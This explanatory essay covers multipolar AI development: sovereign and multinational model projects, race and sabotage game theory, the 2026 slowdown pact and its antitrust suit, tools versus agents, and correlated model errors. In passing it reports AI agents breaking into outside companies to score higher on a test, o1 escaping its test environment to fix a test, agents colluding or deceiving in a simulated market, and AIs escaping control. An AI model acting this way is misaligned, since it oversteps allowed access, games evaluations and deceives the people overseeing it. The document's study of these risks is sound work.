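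Europe's publicly funded model projects are much smaller. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 companies, universities and computing centres, began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, less than a tenth of the cost of training Grok 4. The French company Mistral trains larger models from scratch, but it is private and would exist without the gigafactories. The EU, the UAE and South Korea have made it easier to train models outside the United States and China, but none of them had a frontier developer by late 2026.

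A government can get some of the same independence by downloading a Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the frontier. Washington cut off foreign customers' access to Fable 5 in June, but nobody can take away a model that a government has already downloaded. A sovereign model is worth its extra cost if a country needs to know exactly what went into the training, if existing models handle its language poorly, or if it expects the free releases to stop. It is a poor investment if the government only wants the best model it can run without needing anyone's permission.

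### A frontier model for everyone else

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that countries outside the United States and China, which it calls "bridge powers", build a frontier model together. The 29 researchers and policy specialists who wrote it, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, argue that these countries will be dependent if they buy American and Chinese models and weak if they refuse to use them. They also argue that national champions are too expensive for one country and duplicate one another's work.

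The argument depends on the fixed cost of training, which is the same whether one country pays it or twenty share it. The blueprint projects the cost of the most expensive training run and of the computing cluster used for it.

| Year | Training run | Computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
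| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

If ten countries split the cost of the 2028 training run equally, each would pay $660 million. The partnership would also need money for experiments, staff and several later models. The projections are uncertain, as the blueprint acknowledges, because they extrapolate from past growth rates and leave out researchers' pay.

The benefit of pooling chips could be large. Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in the G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. If three developers shared the American chips equally and the six other countries had equal shares of the 79,000, then by the earlier formula a single country would lag behind each American developer by about 17 months. All six together would lag by less than eight months, which is roughly how far behind China's developers have been.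 This estimate is optimistic, because no government would give all its country's chips to one project and many of the chips already have paying users.

Talent is harder to count. The blueprint says that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count would include anyone from another country who has settled in the United States, even if they don't want to leave. The partnership would have to offer competitive pay, enough computing power and interesting work. The blueprint suggests that a commitment to responsible development might also attract people who are unhappy at private companies. Most training data is already public, so members would mainly share specialised data and the cost of having experts label it.

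Besides funding, the members would have to agree on where to put the main facilities. Researchers work better together, so the facilities would need to be in a few places, and most countries would be paying for buildings in another country. The members would also have to share trade secrets, decide who could use the model for military purposes and let managers act without asking every government. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, much as countries contribute to the physics laboratory CERN, and get access in proportion to what they give.

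CERN and Airbus are encouraging precedents, but ITER, an international fusion reactor that the blueprint also cites, shows how long a multinational project can take. Its members, who each make different parts of the machine, signed their agreement in 2006 and now plan to start research in 2034. Even a one-year delay would be serious for an AI partnership, because a model that would have been at the frontier if finished on time would instead be a year behind.

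The blueprint argues that members shouldn't simply use open-weight models, because licences can restrict military use and governments may stop the release of dangerous models, which would widen the gap between open and closed models. The second reason is stronger, because a country can choose a model with a permissive licence but can't make a foreign company publish the next one. The case for a partnership is much better if open-weight models lag by six months than if they lag by three, and the blueprint's figures range from three months to more than six.

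The partnership would still depend on American chips. The blueprint assumes that members can keep buying them, and making their own would require a separate and very large investment. The US government could therefore slow the partnership as it has slowed China. Members might accept American conditions on who could use the model in return for a secure supply of chips, which would defeat part of the partnership's purpose.

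Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes to avoid that problem by including the United States. The project would be a public-private partnership between the US government, its allies and companies, with access to chips as the main reward for joining. It would start as a pilot, adding a new developer. If the pilot succeeded, the project would grow and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield expects the result to be more legitimate and less threatening than a project led by one country or by large technology companies.

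Allies that join an AI project could be shut out after it succeeds. Britain gave the Manhattan Project its early research and some of its best scientists. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which then spent six years building its own bomb. Members of an AI partnership could protect themselves better if each kept a copy of the model's weights and enough chips to run it, though every extra copy would give spies another target.

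## How rivals respond to a leader: racing, sabotage and agreements

A country or company that falls behind in AI can try harder to catch up, as Britain did with the atomic bomb. It can also try to disable the leader's project, or negotiate limits that bind both sides. Sabotage is mainly an option for states, while the 2026 argument over slowing down was largely among American companies. Most of the theory assumes that one AI system could be powerful enough to decide the contest.

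### Why racing teams cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

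c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of µ determines how much recklessness helps a team. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, while capabilities differ by up to ten points. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions can make up for almost any lack of capability.

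Take two bitter enemies (e = 1) with µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. If one of them reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. With n teams, the gain and the loss balance when

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

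Here s is one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, but with no disasters, each team's expected payoff would have doubled from 0.25 to 0.5.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take more risks. In this example, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/2. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the risk of disaster is 67%.

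If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the leader can maintain a safety level of up to 0.3, because the follower would have to abandon all precautions to catch up. If the leader were any more careful, the follower could overtake it. The average lead is one-third, so the risk is again 67%.

The paper's equations give these risks of disaster for µ = 1:

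| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer in every column. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than caution and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

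In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when competitors don't know each other's capabilities, so publishing benchmarks could make a race more dangerous. A leader that learns its rival is three months behind may skip a four-month safety test to keep its lead. But companies and governments need the same measurements to check whether others are keeping an agreement.

### Repeated releases and surviving losers

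The model has one race and one winner, but in 2026 developers released new models every few months, and a company that came second kept most of its customers. Losing one round hurt it far less than an enmity of 1 implies, so it had less reason to take risks.

Developers can also learn from accidents that aren't catastrophic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

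Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. Real teams might have only a rough idea of one another's capabilities, hate some rivals more than others, or adjust their precautions during the race. The model also fixes each team's capability in advance, so no team can get ahead by spending more.

The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disputes this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which a careful company attracts better staff, and competitors copy its practices to win them back. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but hiring does constrain developers. If customers or staff reward caution, some precautions raise a team's score. The model is therefore a better guide to a race for a decisive strategic advantage than to ordinary competition between chatbots.

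### Disabling a rival's project

A state that expects to lose a race could attack the leader's project instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat already restrains the great powers. It calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

A state that tries to build a superintelligence to dominate the others could lose control of the AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control and gain the power to dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the rivals would disable the project because both outcomes threaten them, and that a state which expects this won't attempt to dominate them.

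A rival state could attack a leading AI developer in increasingly severe ways. Its spies could begin by reading the developer's internal messages. Hackers or bribed employees could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model was disappointing. If that didn't work, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually fire missiles at the data centre. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

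Defending against all of this would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise the data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last on its own. They suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. They also suggest that states put large data centres far from cities, make clear how they would respond to particular provocations, and allow inspections that distinguish an attempt at superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.

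### Would the threat work?

A simple calculation brings together what the threat depends on. Let q be the chance that the rival's project would otherwise end in domination or disaster, k the chance that an attack would stop it, L the harm from domination or disaster, and W the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

q × k × L > W

If q is 20% and k is 50%, the attack makes sense only if it would do the attacker less than a tenth of the harm it is meant to prevent. The leader must also believe that its rival sees things this way.

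Estimating q requires good intelligence about what a data centre is doing, which is easier to hide than the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But METR's staff could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only roughly, even while working inside the company with its cooperation, and a foreign agency with stolen messages would probably be no more certain. If capability doubled every two months, a government that took four months to decide would face a project four times as capable.

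Sabotage would also have to do more than delay a developer, which can keep copies of its weights in several places and move its work to other data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but finds it implausible that deterrence would stop AI progress permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent, which would be dangerously unstable.

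The threat of sabotage may not be mutual either. In the July cyber tests, the best American models got much further through a simulated network attack than China's Kimi K3. If better AI makes a state better at sabotage, the leader can disable its followers more easily than they can disable it. A state might then use sabotage to protect its lead, which would concentrate capability instead of spreading it.

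The threat behind MAIM is harder to make credible than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Mutual assured destruction threatens a response to an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires a state to strike first, possibly against a nuclear power and on disputed evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American leaders may have been willing to accept a Chinese bomb because they had so many of their own. A superintelligence that could neutralise nuclear weapons would be harder to tolerate, so the precedent weakens the case for MAIM but doesn't refute it.

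Keeping an attack secret limits escalation but weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps saboteurs hide. But a developer that blames a failed run on faulty software won't learn that a rival objects to its project. To make its objection clear, the attacker has to act more openly, which may provoke retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* lists military escalation first among the drawbacks of deterrence.

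Followers also benefit from a leader's work, which gives them a reason not to sabotage it. A Chinese developer that distils Claude, for example, would lose a source of training data if Anthropic's next model failed. Sabotage should become more attractive if copying stops working or if the leader doesn't release its best models. Better protection against distillation could therefore make sabotage more likely.

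### A scenario in which nobody cooperates

*Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, considers what would happen if states failed to set up any international system to prevent dangerous AI development. In its central scenarios, AI comes to do most AI research and provides major military capabilities, and the superpowers then race for an overwhelming advantage.

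If such an advantage is possible, the study's forecast is one of three outcomes: one superpower dominates the world, a superpower that is falling behind attacks before it is too late, or people lose control of the AI. Smaller countries can't win the race or stop it by themselves. Their security depends on a superpower winning without a major war, keeping control of its AI and choosing to respect their independence.

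The study's three outcomes depend largely on its assumptions. If several developers remain within months of one another and nuclear weapons still deter invasion, there could be a fourth outcome where rival states have comparable AI and none can dominate the others. The study is more useful for showing what would have to change to avoid its three outcomes than for estimating how likely they are. Hendrycks and colleagues start from similar fears but expect the threat of an attack to stop the race before it leads to war. That requires the leader to take the threat seriously, which it may not do until it is close to winning.

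### Freezing a lead or closing it

A joint slowdown can preserve or remove the leader's advantage, depending on what it limits. Suppose capability doubles every two months and the follower is three months behind, so the leader is 2.8 times as capable. The table shows how many times as capable as the follower the leader would be six months after each limit takes effect.

| Limit | Leader's multiple after six months |
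|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Both slow to one doubling a year | 2.8 |
| Neither may go beyond the leader's present level | 1 |
| Only the leader stops | 0.35 |

A speed limit for everyone preserves the leader's relative position, and the follower needs 18 months instead of three to reach the leader's present level. A ceiling on capability lets the follower catch up. If only the leader stops, the follower overtakes it after three months, provided the follower can keep up its pace without new models from the leader to copy.

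Slower progress could also allow more companies to survive. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market, five firms could survive if each needed a new $4 billion model every year, and seven could if each needed one only every two years. But if the rules that slowed progress also cost each firm $2 billion a year in testing and security, the number would fall back to five.

Companies may fail to slow down even when all of them would prefer to, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each company earns more that year by racing, whatever its rival does.

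An agreement can hold if the situation repeats. A company that cheats gains 2 in the first year, then loses 2 in every later year if its rival responds by racing. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average if the chance of the contest continuing for another year is always at least one half. Agreements should be easiest to keep while companies expect to go on competing, and hardest when one of them thinks it is about to win permanently. A company also gains more the longer it can cheat undetected.

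### From a petition to a lawsuit

American developers began asking for a way to slow down in the summer of 2026. In June, according to Quartz, Anthropic called for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with an accelerator but no brake. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026).

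*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a plan in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improved their models. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said developers would still train new models but would take enough time to make them safe.

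He also wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman replied two days later that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. A day after that, Chris Lehane, who runs policy at OpenAI, said that it had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for some weeks already.

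On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk runs, in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and asked for an injunction and three times their losses. The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, and argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

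The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach known as the rule of reason, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification. According to Lawfare, a pause in AI development could fall into this group if it looked like competitors agreeing to limit output. The companies might then be unable to defend the pause on safety grounds, however strong those grounds were.

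Other cooperation is less risky. Felstead lists joint safety tests, reports of accidents, shared methods and pooled computing for safety work, none of which requires a company to sell less or release a model later. Sharing safety methods could also help smaller developers, which would no longer have to discover them all themselves. Lawfare suggests that the competition agencies issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help with joint research, but probably not with an agreement on when to release models.

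Lehane's statement is good evidence that the companies were cooperating, but weaker evidence that they had agreed to slow down. Their models didn't visibly stop improving that autumn, but models take months to develop, so an agreement made in September might have had little effect by then.

### Who should set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but objects that Amodei's own company is winning the race. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a harsher response from the Trump administration, which saw AI companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption as an attempt to keep competitors out.

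Amodei argues that developers could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage and without the United States losing its lead. A speed limit would preserve both, which is what a follower would dislike about it. But the proposal isn't simply self-serving. If AI research is accelerating, the leader has the most to gain from carrying on, so Anthropic would be giving up a chance to pull further ahead.

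The White House preferred voluntary self-regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could make developers more careful, but it does little to solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a company can still profit from breaking a voluntary promise.

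In November Amodei called for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a limit set by Congress don't have to agree on one among themselves. It would also let elected politicians decide whether to preserve the leaders' advantage or let other companies catch up, for instance by exempting those that are behind. But an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

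### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to discuss AI regularly. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they reached the agreement during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, scheduled the next round of talks for November and decided to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

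The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. They contain no commitment to slow down, limit training or admit inspectors. The incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power company, American officials could use it to explain what had happened before Beijing treated the attack as an act of war. The channel would also make deliberate sabotage a little less likely to escalate.

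Limits on development would be much harder to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities it would prohibit, and because each country would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They suggest AI systems could inspect code and computing on site and report only whether a project was breaking the rules, so neither country would have to show its secrets to foreign inspectors. Both countries would have to trust the inspecting AI, which may be difficult if one of them built it.

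The two governments would also want different limits, because a speed limit would leave China behind for longer, while a ceiling would let it catch up. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its export controls, which would hold back Chinese developers even if both sides kept to the agreement. China would probably want access to more chips in return for accepting a speed limit, and the United States would then have to decide how much of its lead it would give up.

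## Whether many developers mean many tools

Most theories of AI races assume that the winner will own one very capable agent, an AI that plans and acts by itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler instead expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job. If he is right, competition among developers should produce many tools. Otherwise, it could produce several powerful agents or a great many copies of one.

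### Drexler's AI services

Vast knowledge doesn't by itself give a system plans for the world. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translation system might need more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, but it still only receives a text, returns a translation and stops.

The collection of services would be general even if no single service were, because it would include developing new services on request. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. He applies it to a standard worry about superintelligence, that an agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. His version divides the job among separate systems that design experiments, model cells and compare research proposals, while doctors and regulators decide what happens to patients.

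He thinks developers have little reason to build an all-purpose agent instead. Customers pay for results, such as an aircraft design or a car ride, and no single job needs every skill. An all-purpose agent would need all the abilities of the separate services, and combining them makes none of them easier to build. Separate services are also easier to test. A company can collect driving data from a million cars, train an improved driving system centrally, and check it before installing it. Buyers can compare rival designs, or use one company's system to look for faults in another's.

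Drexler's argument about what developers will build doesn't require slow progress or many owners, and it leaves open how many developers there will be. AI services could automate AI research piece by piece, and he accepts that very rapid progress with secret tools could open wide gaps between organisations and concentrate capability in the leader.

He also expects people to keep making the most important decisions. A missile defence system has to react faster than a person can, but a government choosing a strategy has days or months. An AI that could choose well could also offer a list of good options for people to choose from.

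### Why agents might beat tools

The best-known objection comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool waits for a person to approve and carry out its advice, so the person eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. If people take up a share h of the time a job needs, and AI does the rest s times as fast as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

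If people's part of a job takes a tenth of the time, an AI that does the rest 100 times as fast makes the whole job about nine times as fast. However much the AI improves, the job can't become more than ten times as fast while people still do their part. A competitor that replaces those people with the AI gets the full hundredfold gain.

Chess shows how the human contribution can shrink. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later the players mainly picked among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

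Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also act as a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

That last step holds for a system's ability but not for its value to a buyer. A hospital might prefer a slightly less capable system that can't order drugs by itself, because one disastrous order would outweigh years of saved time. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters or of many machines failing together may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

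Developers might also build agents without intending to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to solve harder problems tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

Drexler and Gwern disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Drexler counts an agent with a bounded task as a service, and expects many of them. Their disagreement is over whether people will give AI broad, lasting goals and the authority to pursue them.

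### What the agents of 2026 show

Gwern was right about demand for agents. Developers now compete to sell agents that write software or run long series of experiments with little supervision, and the leading companies use such agents for much of their own work. The TasteVal results also support the claim that freedom to choose experiments is valuable.

Drexler's picture of specialisation has held up less well. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective written more than four years after his report, says he neglected foundation models and gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Developers have instead paid for general training once and adapted the result, because that is much cheaper. A legal assistant, a tutor and a programming agent may look like three tools from three companies but be the same model with different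 instructions.

He was right about much of the rest, though. Developers still train models centrally and test them before release, and people divide large jobs among several agents. People still supply many of the important ideas because agents are much weaker at inventing methods than at carrying them out.

The break-in at Hugging Face and Modal Labs is the most awkward case for Drexler, because OpenAI's agents had only the narrow job of scoring well on a test. Limiting an agent's task evidently doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay within those limits. But the episode isn't evidence that the agents had lasting aims of their own, which was the main fear in older theories of superintelligence.

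AI today therefore consists of general-purpose agents doing mostly bounded jobs, a combination that neither writer quite described. Whether this lasts depends on how much authority people give the agents, and the formula above suggests that the temptation to give them more grows as they get faster.

### Networks of agents

General capability might also appear in a group before it appears in any one system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this a "patchwork AGI". It gives the small example of a group of agents that can produce a financial report even if no single member could. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results.

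The economic argument resembles Drexler's. A frontier model is needlessly expensive for most jobs, so customers choose something cheaper that is good enough. Common communication standards let agents find one another and exchange work, and the network grows denser as this gets easier. The network could then gain general ability slowly, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a network forms without a release, so there is no equivalent point at which to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters that keep exchanging large amounts of information.

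*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes encouraging such networks with "judges", models that assess other models, and "routers", which send each question to the most suitable specialist. Small developers could then win work by being excellent at one thing. Most of the paper's authors work for Martian, a company with an interest in routing, but the argument is reasonable. However, a popular router would be a new chokepoint. If most requests passed through it, its owner could decide which specialists got customers.

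Better individual models weaken the case for a patchwork of agents. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Seven months later, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a long simulated network attack alone, and it wasn't the leading model. Cost is still a good reason to combine agents, but there is less need to combine them to make up for what a single model can't do.

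The DeepMind paper proposes four layers of protection to make networks safe: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. Agents would work in a partly closed environment, under identities that can be traced to a legal owner. Some would have to deposit money that they would lose if they caused harm. Trading would slow automatically when activity surged, and taxes would discourage any group from accumulating a dangerous amount of computing power.

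The market's agents would be useful only if they could affect the world outside it, but every connection that allowed this would also be a way for harm to get out. Careful agents may cost more and lose business to careless ones. Someone with an open-weight model could also stay outside the market altogether. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that making each agent safe doesn't make the group safe. One agent might compile a list of pensioners, another write a persuasive letter in a bank's name and a third post the copies, without any of them handling enough of the job to recognise the fraud.

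### How many independent systems are there?

Two AI systems are independent to the extent that a fault in one tells you nothing about whether the other has it. Counting developers or products can badly overstate how many independent systems exist. A standard result in statistics gives a sense of the scale. If n advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ (rho), averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging those of

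n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. Ten advisers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. Adding more advisers never brings the figure above two.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested how independent AI-written software is by repeating a 1986 experiment. In the original, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students hadn't communicated, yet their programs often failed on the same inputs.

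In the new version, five coding systems replaced the students: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. They made 69 attempts, using 23 underlying models and three programming languages. The researchers kept the 48 programs that passed 200 preliminary tests, then ran each on the same million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

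Faulty programs written by different suppliers' coding systems often failed on exactly the same inputs, as happened in 87 of 158 pairs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

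Variety still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it the average would have been about 173, so voting helped mainly by overruling that program, and did much less to correct the common mistake. If a third of all programs share an error, about a quarter of random groups of three will have a majority with that error.

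The experiment covers one task, with one program for each combination of system, model and language. Broader tests give similar evidence, but it is harder to interpret. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Pairs from the same company agreed slightly more, and so did pairs of more accurate models. The second result is worrying because competition pushes every developer towards accuracy.

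Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed these data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared. They don't conclude that the models are independent. If every model has the same blind spot, the method labels the affected questions as difficult, so the blind spot doesn't show up in the results. Which explanation is correct hardly matters to someone relying on five AI advisers, because all five are wrong at once either way.

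A second developer seems to add some independence. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), repeated reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by models from different companies shared 37% to 46%. But a model's developer is a poor guide to its behaviour. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured how often AI agents in a simulated market sent deceptive, manipulative or collusive messages. The rates varied more than four times as much among versions from one developer as among the developers' averages. Buyers who want independent systems would do better to measure shared errors directly, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) advises.

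### Common owners, clouds and governments

Models with different faults can still stop working at the same time. A failure at one cloud company could interrupt the services of several developers that rent its data centres. A common owner, such as the fund Bernie Sanders proposed, could tell rival companies to stop competing. The American developers all answer to one government, however differently they trained their models.

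These ties call for different remedies. A hospital worried about shared mistakes should buy models trained separately, perhaps on different data. If it is worried about a cloud failure, it needs a second data centre, which can run the same model. A foreign ministry worried about losing access should keep a model on its own computers, even if that model is widely used elsewhere. Downloading the same Chinese model as everyone else therefore makes a country less dependent on other governments but more exposed to technical faults it shares with the model's other users.

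### Four possible worlds

The number of developers and the number of independent systems can vary separately, which gives four cases.

| | One independent system | Many independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One developer** | A national project puts copies of one model to work everywhere | One company sells a hundred tools that it trained separately |
| **Many developers** | Fifty providers adapt the same open-weight model | Competitors train different models of their own |

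A single developer with a single system is the case closest to a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. It would be a singleton only if nobody else could resist the developer or its AI. This case could arise if the leading companies merged, or if AI research accelerated in a way that left every rival behind. If the developer were then broken up, each successor company would start with a copy of the same weights, and their systems would become independent only as the companies trained new models.

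One developer could also own many independent systems. It might do so because specialised tools were cheaper, or because it wanted its AIs to check one another. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably share most of their faults, so they are not a good example of independent systems. The checking would protect the owner more than it protected anyone else, because the owner could replace any system that got in the way. A government could create real competition by making the company sell some of its tools, and this break-up would work at once because the tools were separate from the start.

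A market in which many developers rely on one model looks healthy until something goes wrong with that model. If the leading developer published its best weights, the world would move toward such a market, since few customers would pay for anything worse. Distillation has a milder effect. A student model picks up some of its teacher's mistakes, so ten companies that distil Claude add fewer than ten independent systems. Blocking distillation should make the followers' models more varied, but also weaker. National projects face the same choice. South Korea's rule against reusing foreign components is expensive, but it adds more variety than another adaptation of Qwen would.

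The frontier in 2026 is closest to the remaining case, with several developers and several systems. These share training data, suppliers and governments, so they are less independent than they look. High training costs could reduce the number of developers, while cheaper training or public funding could increase it. But more developers would not turn agents into tools. If customers want an agent that can do anything, several developers will compete to sell them one. A world of many tools would also need buyers who preferred narrow products, or laws that limited what an agent could do without a person's approval.

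### Is a multipolar world safer?

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of building a powerful AI that escapes their control. The danger depends heavily on whether their systems fail independently.

| | Failures independent | All fail together or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI escapes | 41% | 10% |
| Most of them escape | 0.9% | 10% |
| All of them escape | 0.001% | 10% |

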